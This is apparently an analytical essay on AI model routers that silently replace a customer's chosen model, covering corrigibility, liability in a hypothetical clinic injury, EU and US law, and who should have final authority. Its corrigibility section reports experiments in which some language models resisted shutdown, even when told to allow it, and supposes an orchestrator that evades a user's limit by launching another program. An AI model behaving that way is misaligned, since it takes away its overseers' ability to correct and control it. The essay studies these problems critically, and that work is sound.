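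A router can easily make the first mistake. Suppose a customer's contract requires files to stay in Germany, so the customer chooses the only model that runs there. The router scores that model at 0.85 for quality, and it costs $0.40, while another model scores 0.90 and costs $0.20. If the router accounts only for quality and price, it cannot explain the choice, so it treats the order as an error and replaces the model. If it also accounted for data location, the same order would look sensible.

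Learning more from the customer does not fix this by itself. Soares and colleagues had already objected that an agent uncertain about its goal can still resist correction of how it resolves that uncertainty. They imagined an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would study whether opiates or stimulants satisfied people more, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. Similarly, a router that measures only quality and price could study a customer for years without discovering the contract.

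Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey for a trial period, such as the first ten orders, and count how many of those orders it could have explained by some set of preferences. If many can't be explained this way, its model of preferences is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the robot's performance when its model was missing features and didn't reduce it otherwise.

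The humans in these simulations follow a simple formula, so the size of the effects may not carry over to real customers. Still, Milli and colleagues' advice fits routers well. Systems should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but until then they should "err on the side of obedience". A router that detects a strange choice could also ask about it.

### A router does not want to survive

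An obvious objection is that none of this describes a router, which has no plans and no interest in its own survival. Soares and colleagues say that simple agents are easy to program to shut down, and that the problem arises only when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown code, manipulating its programmers or building new agents without off switches. A budget rule can't consider any of these actions. On this view, the law firm has a configuration error, and the word "corrigibility" wrongly suggests a machine that resists correction.

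The evidence for resistance is disputed even for capable models. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent's other goals, such as respect for people's wishes, could outweigh the usefulness of survival. He also re-examines an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When that instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. Thorstad points out that the problem lies largely with one of the 13 models, Grok 4, and that this was a single study of a task in which resistance did no significant harm. He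 also cites some evidence that clearer instructions help. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared.

Perez also emphasises that, in the same experiment, most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising because developers' instructions normally rank above users'. Where a correction enters the stack can therefore matter even when the component that has to obey it is a model.

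This objection can be answered by judging a system by what happens to a correction, regardless of what the system wants. If the firm selects Heron Large and the leases still go to Heron Small, the client is no better off if the cause is a budget rule than if it is a scheming agent. The operator can also test for this without a theory of machine motives, by changing the setting, sending a request, and checking which model answers then and again a week later.

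However, the functional reading leaves out the prediction that makes incorrigibility alarming, which is that a system may try to get around a correction. If the administrator deletes the budget rule and nothing restores it, the problem is over, whereas an agent determined to use Heron Small might look for another way to do so. The reading also makes the requirement not to deceive meaningless, because a gateway that puts the wrong model's name on an answer misleads the lawyer without any part of it trying to. And if every failed correction counts, the reading leads to the absurd conclusion that a broken network cable makes a system incorrigible.

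The term "corrigible" is clearer when kept for the parts of a stack that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, such as an orchestrator. The whole stack can be called correctable or uncorrectable. If a user stops an orchestrator from assigning Opus to its subagents, it might accept the limit, which is the corrigible response. It might instead look for another way to finish the task well, such as starting a separate program that uses Opus, which is at least a mild form of what Soares and colleagues had in mind. The objection weakens somewhat as companies replace routing rules with agents that choose models.

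### Learning from overridden choices

A router that learns from use can also undermine correction by changing the evidence it learns from. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the company continuously trained ChatGPT's router on signals including when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that its owner can freeze after deployment or let learn from a combined score for quality, cost and operational problems.

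Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, point out that once a router is in service, it gets results only from the model it calls. Suppose Heron Large reads 96% of leases correctly and Heron Small 80%, but by bad luck Heron Large gets only three of its first five right. The router estimates Heron Large's accuracy at 60% and switches to Heron Small, which it correctly estimates at 80%. It then collects no more results for Heron Large on leases, so nothing corrects the mistake.

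The usual remedy is exploration, which means occasionally trying a model that looks worse. Wei and colleagues' router picks models partly at random during training, but in use it always picks the one it rates highest. Exploring during use would override some customers' choices to collect data. Honouring explicit choices can provide similar data without overriding anyone, because the router gets a fresh result for Heron Large every time the firm insists on it.

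Replacing a model without telling users can also distort a router's data about what people prefer. For example, a provider might replace the model that 100 users have chosen, when 60 of them would switch back if they knew. If the provider announces the replacement, those 60 switch back. If it doesn't and only five of them notice, five switch back and the other 95 users appear content, although 55 of them would switch back if they knew. Users also cannot switch to a model that is no longer offered. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu in August 2025, people who preferred it lost the most direct way to show that preference in the data.

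Wrong labels can make records inaccurate for anyone who relies on the labels. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 ratings of answers marked "Heron Large", but Heron Small wrote 400 of them. If users approve of 90% of Heron Large's answers and 70% of Heron Small's, the records will show 82% approval for Heron Large. The developer might conclude that Heron Large has got worse and drop it, which would make the override permanent.

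A user whose selections keep failing may also stop making them. The router's owner could then cite the drop in explicit choices as proof that people prefer automatic selection. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns of a related loop, in which AI agents weaken the people who oversee them and training then reinforces the weakened oversight.

These effects follow from how routers collect data, but their size in real services is unknown, and other signals may limit them. One is measured correctness, which does not depend on whether a user noticed a switch. Another is users leaving, as ChatGPT users reportedly did when the GPT-5 router made them wait.

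The problem is worse when a request passes through several layers of a stack. In Milli and colleagues' model, every order reaches the robot unaltered, so the robot can learn even from orders it disobeys. But if the law firm's gateway replaces a developer's choice with Heron Small, the provider's router behind it receives only the replacement and may record that the firm prefers Heron Small. To prevent this, the gateway would have to pass on the original choice along with the replacement, and the router's owner would have to leave overridden requests out of the preference data. The owner could also honour every explicit choice for a random group of customers and compare their behaviour with everyone else's, which would show how far the overrides had distorted the evidence.

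## Who is accountable when the served model is not the chosen one?

Fixing a stack protects the next person who relies on it, but someone still has to answer for harm already done. The law firm's missed break clause might cost a client money, and the same kind of model replacement in a clinic could injure a patient.

Suppose a clinic buys software that reads each patient's record and drafts a list of current medicines before an appointment. The vendor's code specifies model A, and the screen displays that name. Before buying the software, the clinic tested it on 500 old records, and model A left out an important drug in five of them. The vendor reaches its models through a gateway run by another company. When model A is overloaded for forty minutes, the gateway sends the clinic's requests to model B, which the clinic has never tested. Model B leaves warfarin, a blood thinner, off one patient's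 list. The doctor reads the list and prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, and the patient is hospitalized with internal bleeding.

### What each party knew, controlled and promised

| Party | Knew | Controlled | Promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | How model A did on 500 records | Whether to use the software, and how doctors check the lists | Reasonable care, to the patient |
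| Software vendor | That its gateway account had a fallback list | The requested model, the gateway settings and the screen | Software that runs on model A, to the clinic |
| Gateway company | That model B had answered, as soon as it did | The switch, and the fallback list it suggests to new customers | An answer 99.9% of the time, to the vendor |
| Model provider | That model A was overloaded and that somebody had requested model B | How much capacity model A had | That a request for model B gets model B, to the gateway company |

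The provider and the gateway company both did what they had promised. The gateway company also put model B's name in a header, but the vendor's software discarded the header. The vendor had accepted the suggested fallback list when it opened its account and hadn't thought about it since. It broke its promise to the clinic without knowing it at the time, and from the clinic's side this was a silent override.

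### The problem of many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that gives important jobs to computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits them for machine learning. The first is the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harmful result, there may be no single person who both caused it and was clearly at fault. One of Nissenbaum's examples was also medical. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures by several parties.

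The other three barriers also appear at the clinic. People accept bugs as inevitable, which the gateway company might do by calling the Monday switch a "capacity event". People blame the computer, as the doctor does by telling the patient that the AI left out the warfarin. Companies claim ownership of software but disclaim responsibility for what it does, as the vendor's licence may well do.

This explains why all four parties can offer a plausible excuse, but it doesn't show which excuse is weakest. The idea also fits best when a harm builds up from many small contributions. Here a single rule caused one identifiable switch, and somebody wrote that rule and somebody else accepted it. The number of parties also doesn't reduce what each has to answer for. If the vendor should have read the fallback list, that duty holds whether or not the doctor should also have checked the record.

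### Algorithmic supply chains

In 2023, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh traced the same difficulty to how companies assemble AI services. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) credits them with the point that responsibility for a modular system falls on many organisations. They describe an "accountability horizon", beyond which an organisation cannot see its own supply chain. The clinic deals with the vendor and has never heard of the gateway company, while the provider deals with the gateway company and doesn't know the clinic exists.

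*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the user. A supplier may keep the risk confidential, may not know it has created one, or may have supplied something that becomes dangerous only in combination with another company's product. The third reason fits the clinic well, because Model B and the fallback feature are each reasonable on their own but together result in an untested model handling medication lists.

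The supply chain account is better than the problem of many hands at explaining who lacked information, and why. It is less good at separating ignorance that a company couldn't help from ignorance it could have fixed with little effort. For example, the clinic had no way to see the header, while the vendor received it with every answer.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. By these criteria, the vendor is the most responsible. It could have removed model B from the fallback list, which would have left doctors without lists for forty minutes, and they would have read the records themselves. It also knew that the software was for patients, which the gateway company may not have known. This conclusion would change if the gateway company had added the fallback after the vendor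 set up its account, or had put model A's name on model B's answers, as some gateways do.

But somebody has to find out who the parties are before applying these criteria. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* notes that researchers have done relatively little to document the relationships between companies in these chains. The patient's lawyer might need months just to learn that there was a gateway.

### The doctor as a crumple zone

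The patient is most likely to blame the doctor. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving complex automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to the summary published by EPIC, a community of ethnographers who work in industry. Aviation is the standard example. Software controls a modern airliner for most of its time in the air, but US regulations make the pilots legally responsible throughout, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016).

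The pattern fits the doctor, who signed the prescription but had the least control over which model wrote the list. An essay on AIhub adds that people in this position also prevent most failures by correcting the AI's mistakes, and the AI gets the credit for the reliability. If the clinic's doctors had been adding missing drugs for months without reporting it, the vendor's records would show almost no failures.

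However, the doctor may deserve some of the blame, because doctors have a professional duty to check and the warfarin was in the record. How much checking is reasonable depends on how often the list is wrong. A doctor who sees 100 patients a week would expect about one faulty list from model A. If model B's true error rate is 4%, the doctor would get four. The clinic set its checking routine for model A's rate, and nobody was told that the switch had made the routine inadequate. So the doctor is to blame if careful use of model A's lists would have caught the omission, for example because the clinic required a full check before any prescription that interacts with blood thinners. Otherwise, most of the blame belongs to parties further up the stack.

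### What the EU AI Act would require

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems, but most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as triage of emergency patients. For AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. The clinic's software would probably fall in the second group. EU rules on medical devices already apply.

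Under the Act, the vendor would be the system's provider, because it sells the software under its own name, and the clinic would be the deployer. (The company that runs models A and B is the "model provider" here.) Five articles matter most:

| Article | Duty | In the clinic's case |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically, including those that may point to a risk or a substantial modification | A log that omits the switch to model B would arguably fall short |
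| 13 | The provider must tell deployers how accurate the system is, and describe changes it planned in advance | The vendor would have to disclose a planned fallback and could not pass off model A's accuracy as that of both |
| 14 | People must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, and disregard or stop it | A doctor who doesn't know that model B is running is poorly placed to do this |
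| 25 | Whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties | The gateway company might become the provider |
| 26 | Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, report serious incidents and keep the logs they control for at least six months | The clinic must keep its own logs but may never have had the gateway's |

None of these articles explicitly requires a log to name the model that answered. It can be argued that they imply this requirement, because it is hard to see how anyone could identify a modification from a log that doesn't name the model.

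Article 25 is the hardest to apply. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Switching between models A and B would not count as one if the vendor had assessed both and documented the fallback. The vendor did not, and the switch quadrupled the rate of omissions, so it may count. But it is unclear who made the change, because the gateway's software carried it out using a list that the gateway company suggested and the vendor accepted.

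If a court decided that the gateway company had made the modification, that company would become the legal provider of a medical system it may never have heard of, because of a forty-minute overload. The vendor would no longer be the provider of the modified system, although it would still have to cooperate and hand over information. That seems perverse, since the vendor was in the best position to prevent the harm. The better reading is probably that the vendor changed its own product by accepting the list. If the clinic's own technicians ran the gateway and wrote the rule, however, the clinic could well become the provider.

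Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components and services. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs. The vendor could use it to demand notice of every switch.

### Changes to a service under EU consumer law

The EU's Digital Content Directive covers companies that change a digital service after selling it. Beyond changes needed to keep the service working as agreed, a company may alter a continuing service only if:

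- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it
- the consumer pays nothing extra
- the company informs the consumer clearly.

If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the company must also give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can normally end the contract within 30 days.

The clinic cannot rely on these rules directly because they protect consumers, although member states may extend them to small businesses. The directive also excludes healthcare. The directive is more useful to a consumer who pays for a chatbot and picks a model from the menu. If the contract promises model A and the company serves model B, the service doesn't match its description. The consumer can then demand a fix and, failing that, get a price reduction or end the contract. For a continuing service, the company has to prove that it supplied what it promised, which helps a consumer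 who can't see which model answered.

The directive's rules on changes were written with software updates in mind and fit a single rerouted request badly, because nobody can give advance notice of an overload. The company could instead describe its fallback in the contract and label each affected answer, though a vague clause might not count as a valid reason for the change.

A newer EU directive on defective products gives the injured patient a better way to seek compensation. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, and does not require the injured person to prove that the maker was careless. If a company fails to disclose evidence a court has ordered it to produce, the court can presume that the product was defective. The vendor therefore has a strong reason to know which model wrote each list.

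### Deception and the lawsuits so far

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer who acts reasonably and matters to that customer's decisions, even if nobody intended to deceive. The vendor's screen named model A while model B was running. That mattered to the clinic, which had tested only model A.

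The FTC applies the ban to AI products. In August 2026 it finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay a total of $930,000 to settle allegations that they deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service (FTC, 2026). Buyers of marketing services are mostly businesses, so the ban can presumably protect a clinic too.

An FTC proposal from July 2026 comes closer to addressing model substitution. The FTC warned that companies that "alter or steer" the outputs of AI models to comply with laws in Colorado and other states risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) emphasises that the risk to companies comes from undisclosed changes. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop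 Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The proposal concerns the content of outputs rather than which model produces them. But if an undisclosed change to an answer can deceive consumers, an undisclosed change of model presumably can too, and a company that silently reroutes requests to satisfy a state safety law could be exposed on both grounds.

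No court or regulator appears to have decided a case in 2025 or 2026 about serving a different AI model from the one a customer chose. The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, but over safety incidents, according to the headline of CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The closest lawsuit is a proposed class action filed against the AI search company Perplexity on June 17, 2026. According to Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026), the suit alleges that the company sharply reduced Pro subscribers' access to its Deep Research feature and rerouted queries through less capable models without adequate disclosure. Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* adds that the two plaintiffs object to cuts made partway through fixed-term contracts. Even if the allegations are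 true, the rerouting overrode an explicit choice only if the subscribers had named a model.

*Kahn v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), a case about usage limits, raises a similar problem of proof. The complaint alleges that the $200-a-month "Max 20x" plan gives far less than 20 times the usage of the cheaper Pro plan. It also alleges that in July 2025 Anthropic told Pro users to expect 40 to 80 hours a week with the model Sonnet 4, and Max 20x users to expect 240 to 480 hours, which is six times as many. Each subscriber received only the email about their own plan, so none could check the 20x claim alone. Users whose model has been silently replaced have the same difficulty, since each sees only their own answers.

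Anthropic replied that its terms clearly referred to additional use per session and would not mislead a reasonable consumer, according to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026). A federal magistrate judge narrowed the case but let it continue because the advertising was "plausibly misleading" (Law360, *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*). The ruling did not decide whether the advertising was in fact misleading. Still, a company that advertises a model by name and explains its fallback several clicks away may not be able to rely on that explanation to end a lawsuit early.

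### Contracts that reserve a right to substitute

Companies often reserve the right to change what they sell. The complaint against Anthropic quotes its pricing page: "Price and plans are subject to change at Anthropic's discretion." yam News' *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026) reports that the law usually treats access to a model as a service, which makes the warranties that cover goods hard to apply. Contract wording therefore matters especially for AI. The same report suggests that the FTC could object if a company buried its substitution terms in its documents and set defaults that disadvantage the customer.

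Suppose the clinic's contract lets the vendor use "an equivalent model" to keep the service running. The vendor could argue that models A and B score the same on public tests. The clinic could answer that model B omits four times as many drugs. The clause doesn't define "equivalent", so a court would have to decide which measure counts. A clause requiring thirty days' notice before a change of model would help the clinic more, because the Monday switch would plainly have breached it. The clearest term for the clinic would name an exact version of model A and require an error message whenever that version is unavailable.

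The vendor may have promised the clinic model A, while the gateway company promised the vendor only that some model would answer. Many software contracts also cap damages at a year's fees. If the vendor pays the gateway company $500 a month, the cap is $6,000. If the vendor then has to cover $400,000 of the patient's losses, it can recover at most 1.5% of that from the gateway company, whose software made the switch. The patient signed none of these contracts, so the caps don't apply to the patient's own claim, but that claim has to be for negligence or product liability rather than breach of contract.

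### Proving which model wrote the list

Someone has to show that the switch happened before a court can decide whether it caused the injury. Suppose model B wrote 100 of the 1,000 lists the clinic produced that month. At the error rates above, model A's 900 lists would include nine faulty ones and model B's 100 would include four. If the patient can show only that the list was faulty, the chance that model B wrote it is 4 in 13, or 31%. Civil courts generally ask what is more likely than not, so the patient would fail to prove the substitution even though it happened. Matching the time of the list to the forty minutes of overload would show which model wrote it, but the record of those forty minutes belongs to the gateway company.

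A log that names model B shows which model wrote the list, but not whether model A would have done better. Model A would be expected to omit one of every four drugs that model B omits, so there is a 75% chance that the switch caused the omission. If model B's error rate had been only 1.5%, the chance would be 33%, and the patient would probably lose on this point even with a perfect log. A court may also want evidence about this patient rather than averages. An expert could run the same record through both models many times if the clinic saved the request and the vendor can still access the same version of model A.

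In US federal courts, there are several ways to authenticate a document, or show that it is what a party claims. One, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to offer evidence that a process or system "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, found only 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under this rule. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in just two of them. Thirteen also mentioned the simpler method of calling a witness who knows about the item. An employee of the clinic could testify that the software displayed this list on that Monday, which would probably be enough to show the court what the doctor saw but would not identify the model.

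The difference matters when someone relies on the list being correct. The essay describes courts that required proof of accuracy before accepting electronic evidence as authentic, in one case for data from an Apple AirTag. A proposed Rule 707, revised in May 2026, would require anyone who offers an AI system's output without an expert witness to show that it came from reliable methods, reliably applied. Normally they would need an expert to explain how the system had produced it. The rule could not take effect before December 2029. It would cause little trouble for the patient, who is arguing that the list was wrong. But if the clinic wanted to use another patient's list to prove what that person was taking, it could not rely on its tests of model A when model B had written the list.

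Kilpatrick's *Authenticity on Trial* advises litigators to expect demands for system architecture, metadata and vendors' disclosures, and to raise these issues early. How long logs are kept may matter even more than the rules of evidence. A clinic that keeps its logs for the AI Act's minimum of six months might have deleted them by the time a patient sues a year later. Unless another law requires longer storage, the clinic should keep them for as long as a patient can bring a claim.

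### Paying for harm and answering for it

People often use "liability" and "accountability" interchangeably, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that such concepts overlap. Liability is a legal duty, usually to pay. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes accountability as a relationship in which someone must answer to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. The forum might be a court, a regulator or a hospital board. Nissenbaum had already urged people to distinguish the two, partly because a victim can be fully compensated without anyone having to explain what went wrong.

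Suppose the gateway company's insurer settles with the patient and both sides agree to keep the terms secret. The patient is compensated, but the doctor may never learn that model B wrote the list, and the fallback rule may stay in place. Conversely, the company could explain the switch to a medical safety board and remove model B from the lists of all its healthcare customers, yet pay nothing because its contract protects it.

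A notice can shift liability without making anyone accountable. Suppose the vendor adds a line above each list that reads "This answer came from model B." If the doctor prescribes the antibiotic anyway, the vendor can argue that it gave a warning and the clinic ignored it. A court may well agree, at least in part. But the doctor has ten minutes with the patient, doesn't know how good model B is, and can't switch the software back to model A. The notice makes it easier to blame the doctor, which strengthens what Elish calls the crumple zone, but nobody has had to explain why an untested model was on the list of substitutes.

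The doctor should still be notified, because without notice they cannot take extra care. The notice would be more useful if it included specific steps, such as reading the full record, and if it also went to someone at the clinic with the authority to reject model B. Even then, someone who controls the rule should have to defend it.

A gateway company could also log every switch perfectly and treat the log as proof of good conduct, even if nobody had asked whether the switches were sensible. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which draws on a survey of organisations, examines how record-keeping demands can reshape the oversight of algorithms.

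After the bleeding, the clinic should therefore ask the vendor for both compensation and an explanation of why it accepted model B for medical work and why its software discarded the header. The gateway company should supply its record of the forty minutes and say whether its suggested fallback lists take account of what customers use the models for. The clinic has to explain to the patient how it decided how carefully its doctors would check the lists, and why it never asked what would happen when model A was busy. The model provider has the least to explain, unless it knew that model A was regularly short of capacity and had promised otherwise.

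## Which layer should have the last word?

The clinic, its vendor and the gateway company could settle the patient's claim and still disagree about what should happen in the next overload. The clinic wants model A or an error message, while the gateway company has promised an answer 99.9% of the time. One setting has to prevail, and whoever controls it has final authority, meaning that no other layer can override their decision.

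People who build and use these systems have defended four answers. The operator's explicit choice could bind every layer, or the optimizer could decide. The provider could be allowed to override the operator's choice for safety but not for cost. Or authority could depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

### Honour the selection or return an error

The case for making a selection binding is that the person who made it has to live with the result and may have reasons that no router can detect. The Cursor user whose editor switched to Grok wanted it to stop and wait. An error message would have told the user about the problem and let them decide what to do. It could also have prompted someone to fix the cause, perhaps by raising the spending limit.

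A company can still save money under this rule. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending while its token use grew, according to the investor Tunguz, who paraphrases an account by Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong. The company relied on better defaults, routing and caching, and its engineers could still choose any model they wanted.

The main objection to strict obedience is that it makes a service fragile. Errors would have left the clinic's doctors without medicine lists for forty minutes. Some choices, such as a model name copied from an old tutorial, also deserve little protection.

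Defenders of the rule can reply that an operator may select several models in order of preference. If the clinic tests model B and names it as second choice, using model B during an overload follows the clinic's selection. The rule forbids only substitutes that nobody with authority chose. This requires testing a second model, and it doesn't help with the outdated model name from the tutorial. The operator has to accept some waste in return for knowing which model is running.

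### Let the optimizer choose

In 2025, users of Perplexity's search engine complained that it kept switching back to "Auto" mode whatever they had selected, and some suspected that the company was trying to save money. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, denied this. "The user shouldn't have to learn so much to use a product," he wrote in a reply quoted in Al-Sibai's *Perplexity AI CEO Denies Rumors Company Is Disintegrating Behind the Scenes*. He wanted the software to work out whether a question needed a quick answer, a multi-step search or a long investigation.

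According to heise online's *Perplexity CEO denies rumors of financial bottlenecks and IPO*, Srinivas said that reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 were poorly suited to Perplexity's ordinary "Pro" searches, whereas GPT-4o was good at quick summaries. A user who always picks the model with the most impressive name may therefore wait longer for an answer that is no better.

OpenAI made a similar case for GPT-5, whose router brought reasoning models to many more free users without requiring them to understand the model menu. Experts can benefit too. The programmer Ma describes choosing a model for each request as a "cognitive tax". Ma made dozens of these choices a day, each taking two or three seconds. Ma's complaint was about the repeated break in concentration rather than the total time, which would be only two and a half minutes for fifty three-second choices.

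The usual objection is that users can't tell when the router has chosen badly. Tyler Gillam opened a conference talk on routing with this problem (AI Engineer, 2026). In *Why we turned Copilot's Auto mode off by default*, Masseboeuf (2026) explains that three days of measuring its own use of Copilot, a programming assistant, led the tyre maker Michelin to stop making automatic selection the default. He compared six of his beliefs about the feature with the routing records.

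Srinivas told such critics that Perplexity would keep a simple selector for technically adept users. If the selector works, the optimizer decides only for people who haven't chosen, so he concedes a great deal. But the users on Reddit were complaining that it didn't work. His argument supports making Auto the default, but not returning someone to Auto after they have picked a model. He did apologise for a lack of transparency.

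In Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, technology journalist Casey Newton argues that AI companies should offer users control first, and transparency where they can't offer control. Newton, who discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, accepts that there are good reasons to remove model menus. But he thinks users have no reason to trust a company to choose for them, because platforms will push people to the cheapest option when they can. He also asks companies to give several months' warning before withdrawing a model, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm.

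Newton gives a practical reason for transparency. If people can see that ordinary GPT-5 answered a complicated question well, they may stop asking for a slower reasoning model. But transparency is a poor substitute for control when the user, like the clinic's doctor, can't switch back.

### Override for safety but not for cost

The main reason to treat safety differently from cost is that a customer can accept a risk to their own money or time, but has no right to accept one on behalf of a stranger whose computer they might attack. If a model is too expensive to run, the provider can raise the price or limit its use, and the customer can accept the new terms or leave, but the stranger has no part in that negotiation.

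OpenAI applies similar reasoning in the Model Spec, its published description of how it wants its models to act. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can change.

One danger is that the provider decides what counts as safety. It could move long conversations to a cheaper model and say that it was discouraging emotional dependence. Anthropic's restriction on using Fable 5 for AI research may have protected the public, but it also protected Anthropic's lead over competitors.

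A provider can reduce this suspicion by labeling each intervention with its category and publishing how often each category occurs. If safety switches affected 0.5% of requests at 4 a.m. and 3% at 4 p.m., with the same kinds of requests at both times, the provider would have to explain why its classifier flagged more requests when its machines were busy.

A further objection is that protecting a stranger requires only a refusal. If a classifier stops Fable from writing an attack, the intended victim gains nothing when Opus answers the user instead. Safety therefore justifies letting the provider block its own model's answer, but doesn't by itself justify letting it choose a substitute. Defenders can reply that many blocked requests are harmless and that most users would rather have a weaker answer than none. That supports offering a substitute, and perhaps making it the default, but not denying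 users the option of stopping at the refusal.

The need to protect strangers also doesn't justify ChatGPT's model switches during emotional conversations, because the person most at risk was usually the user. OpenAI would need a different justification, such as evidence that people in a crisis are less able to choose and that the replacement model helps them.

### Let the stakes decide

No single layer seems right for deciding every case. Software that suggests films needn't alert anyone when it changes models, but software that pays invoices sometimes should. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an example from the October 2026 Model Spec in which an agent may pay bills automatically but should ask before paying one whose bank details have changed. More generally, when a situation is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption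 or ask instead of deciding silently.

The same principle can guide a choice between models. The expected harm of a replacement is roughly

(extra chance of an error) × (loss from the error) × (chance that nobody corrects it in time)

Suppose Heron Small misses a clause in 16 more leases per hundred than Heron Large, and each miss would cost the client $10,000. If a second lawyer reads every lease before signature and catches 95% of mistakes, the expected harm is 0.16 × $10,000 × 0.05, or $80 a lease. If the client signs without that review, the expected harm is $1,600. If waiting a day for Heron Large would cost $200, the firm should accept the replacement when a second lawyer will review the lease and wait otherwise. The lawyer needs a notice in either case, because the 95% catch rate depends on a careful reading.

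Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, now sells a router designed to take stakes into account. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that it scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten percentage points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. Over 100 tasks, it would fail ten more times and save the price of about 67 Opus tasks. The router is therefore worth using only if a failure costs less than about seven times the price of an Opus task.

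According to InfoQ, practitioners have questioned whether the estimate of stakes stays accurate through a long session with an agent. A user might begin by explaining that the agent is moving a company's payroll database. Sixty steps later, the agent only has to rename a column, which looks trivial to anyone who hasn't read the beginning. Whoever scores the stakes also has the last word in practice, so a provider that wants to save money could design its classifier to rate few requests as important.

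The operator can answer both objections by stating the stakes for a whole job in advance and letting the router raise that level but never lower it. Some operators will mark everything as important and lose most of the savings, but they will see that on the bill. Notifying people then lets them find the cases the software misjudged.

In *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say* (2026), software development writer Markus Eisele gives a different reason to hand control back to a person. He wants a router to make routine decisions but let him see and influence its choice, especially when an investigation gets stuck. In his example, a program creates duplicate orders after a timeout. Finding the setting that controls retries may be easy, but working out what happened after the other system saved the order is harder, and a router may not be able to predict at the start which the job will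 require. A developer can often recognise a lack of progress more easily than a router can estimate stakes.

Eisele also wants to judge a router by what it costs to reach a change he can accept. If a cheap model needs four attempts at 10 cents each, and checking each one takes $5 of a developer's time, the accepted change costs $20.40. If an expensive model succeeds on its first attempt for $1, the change costs $6, including the $5 check. Eisele wants a history of what the assistant read, which claims it checked and where an assumption entered the work, so that he can decide whether to intervene.

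Eisele is also suspicious of his own preferences. In *What It Takes To Trust Automatic Model Routing* (2026), he admits that he wants to try each new coding model, and his earlier piece cites a study of novelty bias in which 48 people used functionally identical technologies presented as old and new. His conditions therefore let the developer and the router correct each other, without assuming that the developer chooses better. Some companies are moving in this direction. In *Model router in Foundry Models* (2026), Microsoft advertises that customers can steer requests when they need to and evaluate cost and quality on their own workload.

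### Rankings written for models

OpenAI and Anthropic have already ranked the parties whose instructions their models receive. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the ranking is called the chain of command:

1. Root rules come from the Model Spec itself, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
2. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by a user's age.
3. Developers' instructions come next.
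4. Users' instructions apply unless they conflict with any of the above.
5. Guidelines are defaults that even the context of a request can displace.

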